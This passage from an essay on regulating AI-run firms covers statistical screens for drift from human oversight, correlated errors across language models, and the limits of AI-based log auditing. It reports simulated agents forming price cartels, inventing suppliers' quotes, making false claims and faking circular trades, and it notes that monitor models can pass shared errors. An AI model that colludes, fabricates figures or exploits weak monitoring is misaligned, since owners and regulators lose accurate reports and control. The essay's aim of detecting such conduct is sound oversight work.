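| 50 | 52.5 | 9.0 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 80 | 48.0 | 7.8 | −0.4 | +1.5 |

The first score is −2.8 instead of −3 because the drifted firm is now part of the average. In the last row, the firms that still have human oversight are the unusual ones. But a screen that flags firms more than two standard deviations from the average would already miss a typical drifted firm once 11 of the 100 had drifted. Using the median instead would help while drifted firms were a minority. With 20 of them, the median would be about 58.4, close to the original 60, but with 80 it would fall to about 46.6.

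Human managers sometimes copy one another's aggressive accounting, but AI-run firms have more reasons to act alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models tested on questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

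Choosing a different supplier helps only a little. Models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 points more often in the second. Accuracy mattered more in the first set. The regression for that set implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74 percent of their shared errors. Firms' mistakes may therefore become more alike as they replace their models with more accurate ones.

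Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from running a business, and the models tested are now old. Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to a business decision. Twenty simulated employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of that agreement is reasonable, because applicants who are a poor match for the job should rank low with every employer.

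A new version of a model could also change many firms at once. After three Claude models had formed price cartels in its simulated businesses, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but did so less often. But in its next test, described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* then reported that Opus 5 had invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. If real firms behaved like the simulated ones, all those that installed an update in the same week could change their conduct that week, even if their owners had not changed any instructions.

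Agent identifiers could reveal this kind of movement. Suppose the 80 drifted firms had all installed the same new model and the other 20 had kept the old one. Grouping the firms by model would give averages of 45 and 60. With a standard deviation of 5 within each group, the standard error of the difference is √(25/80 + 25/20), or 1.25 points, so a gap of 15 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A regulator would then have reason to ask the developer about the update before writing to 80 firms. The comparison would fail if every firm had updated, or if models from different developers had shifted in the same direction.

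### Fixed baselines beside peer groups

The best reply to this problem is to keep an old yardstick. A fixed baseline compares each firm with the original 60 percent and standard deviation of 5, whatever the other firms do now. All of the following figures are averages for 100 firms whose results follow a bell curve, with a cutoff of two standard deviations in either direction:

| What happens | Peer comparison flags | Fixed baseline flags |
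|---|---|---|
| One firm falls to 45 percent | That firm, and about four others by chance | That firm, and about four others by chance |
| 80 firms fall to around 45 percent | Fewer than one of the 80, and about 5 of the other 20 | About 67 of the 80, and one of the other 20 |
| All 100 fall to around 45 percent for a harmless reason | About 5 | About 84 |

The last row shows why the regulator should keep the peer comparison too. Firms might move away from the baseline for a harmless reason, such as having agreed to let agents reorder routine supplies, so that people no longer approve purchases that needed little thought. The regulator should ask what changed across the industry if a firm looks normal beside its peers but far from the baseline, and should ask the firm itself if it differs from both.

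Comparing the firms' average with a fixed baseline can also reveal a change too small to notice at any one firm. If 100 firms vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of their average is 5/√100, or 0.5 points. A drop of 1.5 points in the average would then be three standard errors, but less than a third of one firm's standard deviation. Firms that share models will not vary independently, so the margin of error would be wider. Publishing the average every quarter would still be an easy first step, since it requires no judgment about any particular firm.

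However, someone has to choose the baseline. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many large systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people. The first year of data might already include a lot of drift. The 60 percent figure may not be meaningful either, because an owner who carefully approves 20 percent of decisions may have more control than one who approves 90 percent with little scrutiny.

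For a single firm, the owner's written instructions are a better baseline, partly because drift is defined by what the responsible people intend. If the owner has said that a person must approve every purchase above $10,000, an inspector can count the purchases that went through without approval. Owners might rewrite the instructions to match what the agents already do, so the regulator would need dated copies. If a limit rose from $10,000 to $100,000 over three years, the regulator would have reason to ask whether the owner had proposed each increase or merely accepted the agents' suggestions.

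### Learning without past cases

A model for detecting drift would have almost no past cases to learn from. A register of cases built from press reports would, like fraud records, be biased toward the cases people noticed.

Simulations could supply the first labels. *CoffeeBench* records every proposal, message and trade, so researchers know what each firm did. Of the 36 runs in the table of roasters, 15 contained an inflated circular trade. That is far too few to train a good model, but more runs would require only computing time, at about $124 per 90-day run, or around $124,000 for a thousand. A detector trained on these runs might learn patterns specific to GPT-6 Astra and miss those of other models. Researchers could guard against this by testing it only on models left out of the training data, just as fraud researchers test on later years.

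Regulators could also begin with a method that needs no labeled examples, as the SEC did to find investment advisers with unusual filings. Random inspections, like tax authorities' random audits, would then show whether the unusual firms had drifted, although with only a handful of AI-run firms there would be little to sample.

### Checking reports that the AI wrote

At an AI-run firm, the agent that made the decisions may also write the report about them. Agents that made false claims about refunds in a simulation might also claim approvals they never received. A screen can guard against this by taking as much of the record as possible from sources the agent doesn't control. In *CoffeeBench*, the server that kept the ledger was such a source. For a real firm, the sources could be its bank, the developer whose model it runs and the businesses it deals with.

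Matching two firms' records of a deal would expose a firm that had invented a sale, but it would miss a pointless sale that both firms had agreed to. The roasters' records, for example, would have matched. Bank records would have shown that no money had changed hands, and a simple price check would have shown the rest of the problem.

Inspectors could check the approvals by asking the people named in them. If a firm reported 600 approvals and had made up a tenth of them, a random sample of 50 would include at least one fake about 99.5 percent of the time. The check would rely on people remembering what they had approved, so it would also be a useful test of whether they were paying attention.

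The regulator will probably want AI to read the logs, and its model may make the same mistakes as the firm's model. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Suppose a firm's model makes 100 errors, and the regulator's model would also get 50 of those cases wrong. If the two models gave the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those 50 cases, the rate found in the first set of questions, the regulator's model would pass 30 errors as correct. If each model instead chose at random among three wrong answers, it would pass about 17.

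In Project Vend, for example, adding a second AI agent did not provide an independent check on the first. The two agents, Claudius and Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model, and both were ready to sign a contract to sell onions at a price fixed months ahead. A staff member then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

A regulator could use a model from another developer. This might help, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused trades that GPT-6 Astra proposed in the roaster case, but models from different companies also share errors. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's error rate on cases with known answers, separately for every model it judges. For a regulator, this would mean planting known problems in sample logs before relying on the results. The regulator should also have people read some logs that its model has passed, and keep simple rules that no language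 model applies, such as the price limit that exposed the roasters.

### Drift that breaks no law

Some drift would not show up in the accounts. A family might own a chain of bakeries and want them to serve their neighborhoods. If its AI agents found that bulk orders from other firms' purchasing agents were more profitable, they might close the shop counters over five years and sell nearly everything to those buyers. Profit would rise and every figure would be accurate, so an auditor would have nothing to correct and a fraud screen would rank the business among the safest.

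Activity records could show the change if they included the share of sales to other AI agents. But an inspector couldn't tell from that figure whether the family minded, and there would be nothing to prosecute. An appropriate response would be more like an SEC comment letter than an investigation. The regulator could tell the owners what had changed and ask whether they had intended it. The owners could then change their instructions or leave things as they were.

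A screen that checks firms one at a time could miss a broader drift, because many owners might be content to delegate more each year. None of their firms would have drifted from what its owner intends, yet the economy as a whole could still move away from human direction, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. They warn that growth might look healthy by the usual measures while this happened. A regulator could detect the change only by adding up the same records across all firms and comparing the totals with those of earlier years. Governments and voters would have to decide whether to stop it, because no individual firm would have done anything its owner wanted to undo.
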